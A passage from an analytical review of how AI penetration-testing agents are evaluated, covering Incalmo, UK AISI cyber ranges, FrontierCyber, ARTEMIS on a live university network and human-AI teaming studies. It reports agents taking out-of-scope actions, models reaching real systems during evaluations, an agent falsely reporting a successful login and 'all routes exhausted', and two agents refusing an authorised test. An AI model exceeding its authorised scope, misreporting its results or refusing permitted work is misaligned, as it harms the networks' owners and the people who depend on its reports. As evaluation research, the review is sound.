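Both specialised systems beat Codex, and MAPTA also cost less, at $0.21 per task compared with $0.27. This is better evidence for specialised harnesses than Peng and colleagues' ranking, where a system could lead a baseline just by making more parallel attempts. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. On the same model, MAPTA would have led OpenCode by about 24 points and Pi by about 27. Codex was the right choice for a demanding test, but a developer could make a new system's harness look much more effective by comparing it with a weaker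 plain agent.

The comparison itself also has weaknesses. The researchers did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, whose developers had used their own budgets and copies of the benchmark. About 40 targets needed repairs before Codex could attempt them, so the tasks were not identical. PentestGPT V2's lead is also small enough for rounding to matter. Its score of 85.0% does not correspond exactly to any whole number of tasks out of 104. If it stands for 88 tasks, the difference falls to 4.8 points, which counts as adding "little benchmark-visible value" on the paper's own scale.

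Each model upgrade raised the score more than either specialised harness did. In the unchanged Codex harness, the average score rose by 12.5 points per upgrade, from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, which solved 96 of the 104 tasks in each pass. PentestGPT V2's highest published score, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5, is slightly lower than plain Codex's score with GPT-5.5.

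The spending limit rose along with the model, from $0.75 per task for GPT-5 to $1.50 and then $5.00, so not all of the improvement comes from the model. Some improvement remains when only successes that cost $0.75 or less are counted. By that count, GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks, while GPT-5 solved 70 in a single pass and 81 in two passes combined. This adjustment is imperfect, because an agent with a lower spending limit might have worked differently from the start.

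GPT-5.2's results show that testing a model in only one harness can be misleading. It was the weakest of the five models in both harnesses that Peng and colleagues tested, finding flags in 50% of its runs in XBow-Competition and 66% in CTFSOLVER. In Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models, it solved 79.8% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues used a harder selection of tasks, which explains some of the gap, but their logs show that the model's tendency to stop early also contributed.

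### Why changing both at once prevents attribution

Suppose that developers replace harness A and model 1 with harness B and model 2, and the score improves. Writing S(A, 1) for the score of harness A with model 1, the improvement splits into two parts:

S(B, 2) − S(A, 1) = [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)] + [S(B, 2) − S(A, 2)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new model in the old harness, and the second is the effect of the new harness on the new model. Both contain S(A, 2), the score of the old harness with the new model. A paper that changes harness and model together does not measure this score, so any division of the improvement between the two is a guess.

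PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.2 scored 85.0%, 17.7 points more than plain Codex with GPT-5 (67.3%). Plain Codex with GPT-5.2 scored 79.8%, so changing the model accounts for 12.5 points of the difference and changing the harness for the other 5.2.

Even this division depends on whether the harness or the model changes first. Peng and colleagues report results for all four combinations of two harnesses, XBow-Competition and CTFSOLVER, and two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. XBow-Competition scored 77 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and CTFSOLVER scored 84 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an improvement of seven points. If the model changes first, the score rises from 77 to 94, and the new harness then lowers it by ten points to 84. If the harness changes first, it raises the score by 11 points to 88, and the new model then lowers it to 84. Neither order is more correct, so in such a case the harness's effect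 can only be stated for a given model.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger experiment, mainly on programming tasks. They ran seven models through three harnesses and then repeated runs without changing anything. Switching the harness changed about as many task outcomes as running the same harness again. Where the data allowed them to put a limit on the difference between two harnesses, the limit was two to five points. The exceptions did not all favour the same harness. OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points on one model and led by 14 on another. These figures may not carry over to penetration testing, because repairing software is different from attacking it. Penetration-testing studies could still use the same test and check how much the old harness varies from run to run before crediting a new one with a five-point gain.

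Testing every model in the same harness is sometimes impractical, because companies design their agent software around their own models. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of how models find vulnerabilities in source code, ran Claude models in Anthropic's software, GPT models in OpenAI's, and most of the others in a minimal shared harness. The researchers warn that differences between the models' results are partly due to these harnesses, and they treat the rates of false reports as a rough indication rather than a clean ranking.

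### Incalmo and attacks on whole networks

The strongest evidence for specialised harnesses comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which used 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of them, while an ordinary agent with a command line succeeded on three. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference between models cannot explain the result.

A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset (an important machine or set of data) in any of five trials, each lasting up to 75 minutes. That definition is generous, but Incalmo also did much better than the ordinary agent by stricter measures. Incalmo obtained a critical asset in all five trials on 28 networks, and the ordinary agent did this on none. Over the five trials together, Incalmo found every critical asset on nine networks and at least half of them on 21. The ordinary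 agent found at most 24% of the critical assets on any network.

In most systems, the language model decides what to do and writes the commands. Incalmo's model only plans, choosing from five broad kinds of task, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine. Conventional programs then carry out the tasks. Other components keep a record of the network, work out possible routes through it, and maintain connections to the machines that the system has taken over.

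Singer and colleagues tested these parts on ten of the networks:

- With ten different planning models, some of them small and cheap, Incalmo succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks.
- Without the five broad tasks, it succeeded on none, whichever model it used. The model had to choose from 19 fixed low-level actions instead.
- When the model could no longer consult the record of the network and the possible routes, Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model.
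- With language-model agents in place of all the conventional programs, it failed on all three networks tested. Those agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had at most ten interactions per task.

On the XBOW tasks, replacing the model usually made more difference than adding a specialised harness. In the Incalmo experiments the harness mattered more, since a small model using Incalmo did better than a much stronger one with an ordinary command line. The ablations suggest that the largest contribution comes from handing the technical steps to reliable conventional software, which leaves the model fewer opportunities to make mistakes. This doesn't show that more agents, longer instructions or a more elaborate memory would have helped in the same way.

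The ordinary agent was also a weaker baseline than it may appear. It was a model with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, and it did best of the existing systems that the researchers tried on the first ten networks. It kept all tool output in its context, whereas current coding agents condense it. In one run, 108 commands filled the context with 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. The result shows that Incalmo beat a simple command-line agent from 2025, and its lead over Codex or Claude Code might have been smaller.

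Another problem is that the same group built both the system and the test. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledged in June 2025 that the developers had made some of Incalmo's tools specifically for the test scenarios, and that attacks on real networks would need new ones. That statement was about an earlier version, tested on ten networks. The later set includes 30 networks with computer-generated layouts, which are a better test of whether the planner can navigate an unfamiliar network, but less of a test of whether the toolkit covers the vulnerabilities a real company might have. As with CTFSOLVER's stored attack, some of the measured advantage probably comes from having the right tool ready.

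### Whether short tasks hide the value of structure

Short tasks may understate what a harness adds, because success rates multiply from stage to stage. If a harness raises the chance of completing each stage from 90% to 95%, it adds five percentage points on a one-stage task but raises the chance of finishing ten independent stages from 35% to 60%. A better model has the same effect, so long attacks should also widen the differences between models. They did not in Incalmo, presumably because conventional programs carried out the steps on which weaker models would have failed.

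Peng and colleagues' scores on the web tasks offer some support for the idea. LuaN1aoAgent, which keeps its plan and its evidence in two graphs, scored eight points less than the Kimi baseline on easy tasks, nine more on medium ones and ten more on hard ones. The pattern is the same against the Claude Code baseline. However, the ten points on hard tasks represent only two flags. VulnBot and PentestGPT also use structured plans, a graph and a tree respectively, but neither captured a flag on the hard tasks.

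Saturation also limits how much advantage a harness can show over plain Codex on the XBOW tasks. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 solves 96 of 104, so even a perfect harness could add only eight tasks, or 7.7 percentage points.

The harness can make more difference on whole networks, but newer models have begun to manage without the special toolkit. With Claude Sonnet 4, the ordinary agent in Singer and colleagues' experiment took only part of the data from a network modelled on the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took all the simulated personal data from such a network using only a command line, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic reports that it succeeded in two of five trials on that network, and that it still needed the toolkit to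 make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

Short web tasks therefore probably understate the value of structure for long attacks, at least with the models of 2025, but Incalmo's 37-to-3 result overstates how much it helps. A fairer test would give a current coding agent the same ready-made attack programs as Incalmo and run both on the same networks with the same model. Singer and colleagues' version without the broad tasks comes close to this test, but it restricted the model to 19 fixed actions, whereas a coding agent could also have written its own programs, which plain agents do well on the web tasks.

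## Whole-network tests by government institutes and AI companies

Some of the most demanding tests of whole attacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines on which an agent can attempt an attack from first access to final goal. AISI originally adapted public CTF tasks, but Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. In a statement on SpecterOps's page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security company with designing and building its ranges.

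### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" models a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a complete attack as 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords or accounts. It must explore, take control of one machine after another, and finally reach a protected database.

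Each step depends on earlier ones, so a run that gets stuck usually ends there. Evaluators count the completed steps, so unfinished runs get partial credit, as they do with AutoPenBench's milestones.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

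These figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the unfinished ones. The hardest steps therefore probably come late in the chain, which would mean that a model that completes half the steps has done less than half of the difficult work.

Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expects it would have done better with a larger budget. At the prices AISI gives, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so one would have been affordable.

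By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs, up from three of ten for the earlier version. Chance alone could explain a difference of this size. If nine successes fell at random among twenty runs, one group of ten would lead the other by at least three about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed, so the improvement is probably real. Both versions had the same public name, so a result for "Mythos Preview" means little unless the evaluator states which version was tested.

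The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section, so its failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish any runs, completing three of ten.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, but AISI's later account, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three. AISI ran the tests, so three is the figure to use, although AISI doesn't explain the change. The difference matters little, because a model with a 25% chance of completing each run would score either two or three out of ten in about half of such tests.

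| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

AISI also ran two open-weight models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a full-length run cost $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. AISI points out that the step counts do not show why a model stalls. It may lack the security skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep following a long plan, which a better harness might help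 with.

The networks in all these runs had no active defenders or defensive software, and the runs did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

### Time horizons

A range gives detailed information about one attack, but it is poorly suited to measuring progress over several years because weak models finish none of it and strong ones soon finish all of it. To measure long-term progress, AISI uses a model's cyber time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model can complete with a given probability, and AISI's main threshold is 80%.

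To calculate it, AISI starts with a collection of short, self-contained security tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. The models then attempt the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. AISI uses their success rates to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. This is how long the work would take an expert, and the model may take more or less time.

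AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one.

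The second estimate of the doubling time doesn't depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a similar 4.2 months. The agreement is reassuring, but the two groups tested many of the same models, so a burst of progress in those models would shorten both estimates.

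Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A horizon of 16 minutes that doubled every 4.7 months would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at security when it came out. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

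AISI did not shorten its 4.7-month doubling-time estimate. It was unsure whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not tell from its tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and six long tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks of that length would have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six in a random sample. AISI also had few human timings for its six long tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

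Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The resulting horizon describes what a model can do in a simple harness with a fortieth of the token budget that AISI allows on its ranges. The 4.7-month figure is therefore a reasonable summary of progress up to February 2026, but it does not measure the rate in December, and extending the curve to the present will probably underestimate current models.

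### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the April results by building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that it follows many practices defenders recommend. The NCSC reviewed the design.

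AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that, unlike in The Last Ones, its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

Without a planted route, the test is much more like a real penetration test, in which nobody knows beforehand whether the tester will get in. But evaluators can no longer list the steps in advance, award credit for each, or be sure that a perfect agent would succeed, so a failure may mean either that the agent is weak or that the network is secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are informative only because two other models succeeded.

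| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%.

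GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Press reports lead with this run, but the median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The median cost is still far below the thousands of dollars that a human test costs. However, it covers only model use, and a customer would also have to pay someone to define the scope, supervise the run and check the findings.

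Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks because they all had the same target. If its builders overlooked one serious weakness, a capable model could find it in every run. The 300 servers built from 30 vulnerabilities had a milder form of this problem. To estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into well-secured networks in general, AISI would learn more from a dozen different ranges than from another dozen runs on this one.

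The range was saturated in its first test. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Success rates on it can no longer separate the two Astra models, which still differ in time and cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, though the two models are only 12 points apart on ExploitGym, where each task requires a single working attack. The gap is presumably wider on Zero Energy because small advantages multiply over the stages of a long attack.

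Constantin reports that, besides using known tools, the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools as needed, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can write its own programs during an attack has less need for ready-made ones like Incalmo's, though nobody has published a comparison on Zero Energy with and without a specialised toolkit.

### What the Zero Energy runs leave open

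A configuration error makes the result harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports that it gave the models access to internal resources beyond the boundary AISI had intended. The builders had not planted an attack route, but the error apparently left part of one open. If this meant the models didn't have to gain initial access themselves, their success is stronger evidence that they can move through a secured network than that they can break into one from outside.

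Real companies make configuration errors too, so the runs are still valid evidence of useful skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the range remained difficult, if its runs also contained the error. AISI could measure the error's effect by correcting it and rerunning the same models.

Zero Energy also had no security team on duty. This may matter more than the configuration error, because the median run lasted over 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days for GPT-6 Astra. On a company network, defenders could notice unusual activity during that time, disconnect machines and change passwords. They might also notice nothing, as has happened in many real break-ins. Tests on a range without defenders cannot measure how often an agent would be caught, or how much slower it would be if it had to avoid attention. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time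 response, which would help to measure both.

The network was smaller than a typical company's, so an agent had less to search but also fewer forgotten machines to exploit. It had no internet connection, so the models could not look anything up or download tools. The isolation was also a safety measure, because models from four companies had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

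AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards (the training and filters that make them refuse harmful requests) and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results therefore show what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests from legitimate penetration testers might also be refused, in which case the public version would perform worse than the one AISI tested.

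Contamination is less of a concern than with most benchmarks because the range was new and private, so no published solution could have entered the training data. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, however, because the range is private. So far AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same week, warned that these models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning may be good advice, but it is not independent confirmation of the result, because the centre had helped design Zero Energy.

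### FrontierCyber and the meaning of "hardened"

Under its safety framework, OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical", a level above "High", if the model can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition.

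The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, each challenge has a goal that the evaluators can verify, but no planted weakness. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

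| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra left 140 challenges unsolved, including most of the medium and hard ones and all of the elite ones. Some of these may have no solution, since nobody planted a weakness. The difficulty labels are also questionable, because Irregular's experts assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and their predictions evidently did not always hold for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. A model's solve rate at one difficulty level, such as 39% of hard challenges, should therefore carry less weight than its total.

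Irregular does not state how many attempts each model had, what its budget was, or how many of the 86 solutions involved new flaws. The solutions involved several new flaws, some in widely used software and in mobile devices, and Irregular is reporting them to the vendors. In one browser challenge, the evaluators had switched off a layer of protection, so the model's solution would not have fully compromised an ordinary computer.

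Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, yet GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, in every run that finished. These results are compatible because "hardened" means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy is a well-configured network with many parts, and an attacker needs only one combination of parts that the builders failed to secure. A hardened product may have a much smaller attack surface, and its vendor may have spent years removing flaws. GPT-6 Astra's results are therefore stronger evidence for the second condition of OpenAI's threshold than for the first, which requires success against many hardened real-world systems.

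Irregular ran two other sets of tests. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The other set contains 22 narrower challenges in three areas. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks (GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%), 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (85%), and 52% on evasion (51%).

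If these evasion tasks fairly represent what it takes to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra became much better at attacking but no better at hiding. An undefended range does not test hiding, so Zero Energy's perfect scores could fall considerably once AISI adds a security team.

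## Tests on live systems: human testers, damage and authorised limits

A live network has forgotten machines, weaknesses that nobody planted, and users who depend on it during the test, whereas even a realistic cyber range contains only what its builders put there. A test on a live network can show whether a system finds real weaknesses, but the evaluator also has to check what the system broke or exposed and whether it stayed within its scope.

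### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had people and agents test the same live network. It belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which testers could reach only through a private connection. Every tester received an ordinary student account and the same kind of attack machine.

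The researchers recruited ten professionals and ran six existing agent setups: Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo, and CyAgent (the Cybench project's agent) on each of two models. They also ran their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor keeps a task list and starts sub-agents. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version, A1, used GPT-5 throughout, while the other, A2, used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

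A live network has no flag, so the researchers scored each valid finding and added up the points:

Score = Σ (Tᵢ + Wᵢ)

W is the severity of finding i, from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. T is its technical difficulty, which combines how hard the weakness is to detect (D) and to exploit (E), each rated from 1 to 10. A tester who exploited the weakness got D + E, and one who only confirmed it got D − 0.2E. A critical weakness with D = 2 and E = 5 was therefore worth 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed. Oddly, confirming a weakness earned less the harder it was to exploit.

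| Rank | Tester | Submitted | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person P1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS A2 | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person P2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person P4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Person P5 | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Person P3 | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
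| 7 | ARTEMIS A1 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Person P8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 9 | Person P9 | 6 | 83% | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| 10 | Person P10 | 6 | 100% | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 12 | Person P6 | 4 | 75% | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| 13 | Person P7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
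| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

A2 beat nine of the ten people, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring rule. It would also come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The top human ranks depend more on the rule. P1 found only one critical weakness and would drop to fourth on severity alone. P4 had as many valid findings as P1 and the highest severity score, but placed lower overall because they apparently exploited few of those findings. The instructions may partly explain this, since the researchers told the people to work as they normally would and give a client the best value, but told the agents to "find, exploit, and log" everything they could.

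The agents made false reports more often than the human testers did. Of the 71 findings that the people submitted, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. One of ARTEMIS's seven rejected findings was a duplicate and the other six were wrong, even though it had a component for catching such errors.

Nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses in a live network, so the share that each tester missed is unknown. Together, the human testers found 49 different weaknesses, but no one person found more than 13. Most of the 49 appeared in only one or two people's reports, so another ten testers would probably have found more. Human testing is therefore a rather patchy standard to compare agents with.

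### What the comparison says about harnesses

Three of the entries ran on GPT-5. CyAgent scored 19.4, Codex 38.6 and ARTEMIS A1 53.2. On Cybench's CTF tasks, the same model solved 45.9% in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The contrast between the two sets of results fits the suspicion that short tasks hide what a harness contributes. Much of the contribution here may come from keeping the model working longer, since Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full time.

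The three agents missing from the table found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so their zeros reflect the safeguards of the underlying models in those harnesses, not skill. Incalmo stalled while exploring the university's network, which the researchers attribute to its rigid task graph. This adds to the doubt about how far its success on its developers' own test networks carries over to other networks.

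Each version of ARTEMIS had only one run, so chance may account for some of the 42-point gap between them. All the models date from 2025, so a current model might rank quite differently.

### Time, cost and conditions

The human testers had up to ten hours of active work within four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. But those ten hours included roughly 28 hours of sub-agent work, because ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and up to eight. P1 had a different advantage, having explored the public part of the network extensively before receiving the attack machine.

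ARTEMIS may also have benefited from the human tests. The researchers designed a second version of the harness after comparing ARTEMIS's work with that of P2, a human tester. If the scored runs used that version, the harness's design drew on P2's experience of the same network.

The A1 version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour and the A2 version cost $59. AppSec Santa, a website about application security, writes that ARTEMIS beat nine of ten human testers at $18 an hour, but this combines A2's rank with A1's price. A1 beat five. The paper's figure for a professional, $60 an hour, is based on the average US salary, so A2 saved almost nothing by that measure. Clients normally pay a testing company more than its employees' salaries, so a comparison with the price to clients would favour the agents more. But a researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it at any time, and a member of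 the university's IT staff watched the network. If a client had to pay one such observer $60 an hour, A1 would cost $78 an hour.

Everyone faced easier conditions than in a real attack because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short compared with most commercial tests, which last one to two weeks.

### Where ARTEMIS did worse and better than people

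ARTEMIS had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten human testers found a critical weakness that gave remote control of Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS examined the same product but reported only minor configuration faults before moving on. It also reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

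The same reliance on text helped ARTEMIS in another case. Modern browsers would not open an old server's management page, and the human testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page without a browser and found a critical vulnerability that no human tester had reported.

To test whether the missed weaknesses were beyond ARTEMIS's ability, the researchers gave A1 hints about four of them, at five levels of detail. A1 found each weakness at least once, and the researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it. The results were erratic, however, as A1 found the remote-control weakness when given only the machine's address and again with a medium hint, but missed it with the most detailed hint. A1 had only one attempt at each level, so the trial does not show how often it would find these weaknesses.

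### Bug bounties

In a bug-bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to report weaknesses in its products and often pays for valid reports. The HackerOne platform runs such programmes and ranks participants. According to AppSec Santa, XBOW, the company behind the 104 web tasks, reached first place there with its autonomous system in June 2025 and later reported more than 1,060 valid submissions. These are the company's claims about its own product, and no published experiment supports them.

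XBOW's accepted reports still have some value as evidence. When a programme accepts a report, someone with no stake in XBOW's success has judged that the weakness is real and worth knowing about. The targets are also live products that their owners have tried to secure, so an accepted report is better evidence of practical value than a flag captured in a practice task.

But acceptance applies to one report at a time, and provides little information about the system that produced it. It does not show how much people helped, for instance by choosing targets or removing bad reports before submission, nor the cost or how many weaknesses the system missed. The total is also given without the number of submissions, so the share that were valid is unclear. If 97% of XBOW's submissions were valid, as with the people in the ARTEMIS study, 1,060 valid reports would imply about 1,090 submissions. At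 A1's rate of 55%, they would imply more than 1,900, and the programmes would have had to read and reject over 860 of them.

A high rank also partly reflects volume. Software can examine hundreds of products in the time a person needs for a few, so ranking first doesn't mean it would do better than a good human tester on any given product.

### Human testers with a model

Most professionals can combine their own testing with an agent's. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. In the past year, 95% had used language models for penetration testing, and 87% of those users still had to intervene at least some of the time. Even if a model could do all the technical work, 85% of all respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risk.

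The researchers then ran an experiment with 40 testers, matched into 20 pairs mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could use no language model. Each tester had eight hours on a separate copy of the same simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

| | With a model | Without | Agent alone |
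|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Severity score, average | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None |
| Testers who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had more findings and a higher score. But the best individual result came from a tester without a model, and the unassisted group found 16 weaknesses that the assisted group missed, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

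The agent alone outscored the average assisted tester but never got past the outer network. It kept working on one application there, which produced many findings but no way into the internal network. One tester, A10, also started on that application, then told the model to switch to another and reached the internal network. A12 asked the model to continue after it reported that all routes were exhausted, and it found another way in. A13 accepted a similar report and stopped. These testers contributed mostly by deciding where to look next and when to continue, which a count of findings would not have shown.

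The extra findings also made more work for reviewers. Experts examined 411 candidate findings from the assisted group and 139 from the other group. They rejected 105 (25.5%) of the assisted group's findings and 27 (about 19%) of the other group's, so the difference in quality was moderate, but the assisted group produced nearly four times as many rejected findings. Some reports named the wrong machine or described a suspected weakness as a completed attack.

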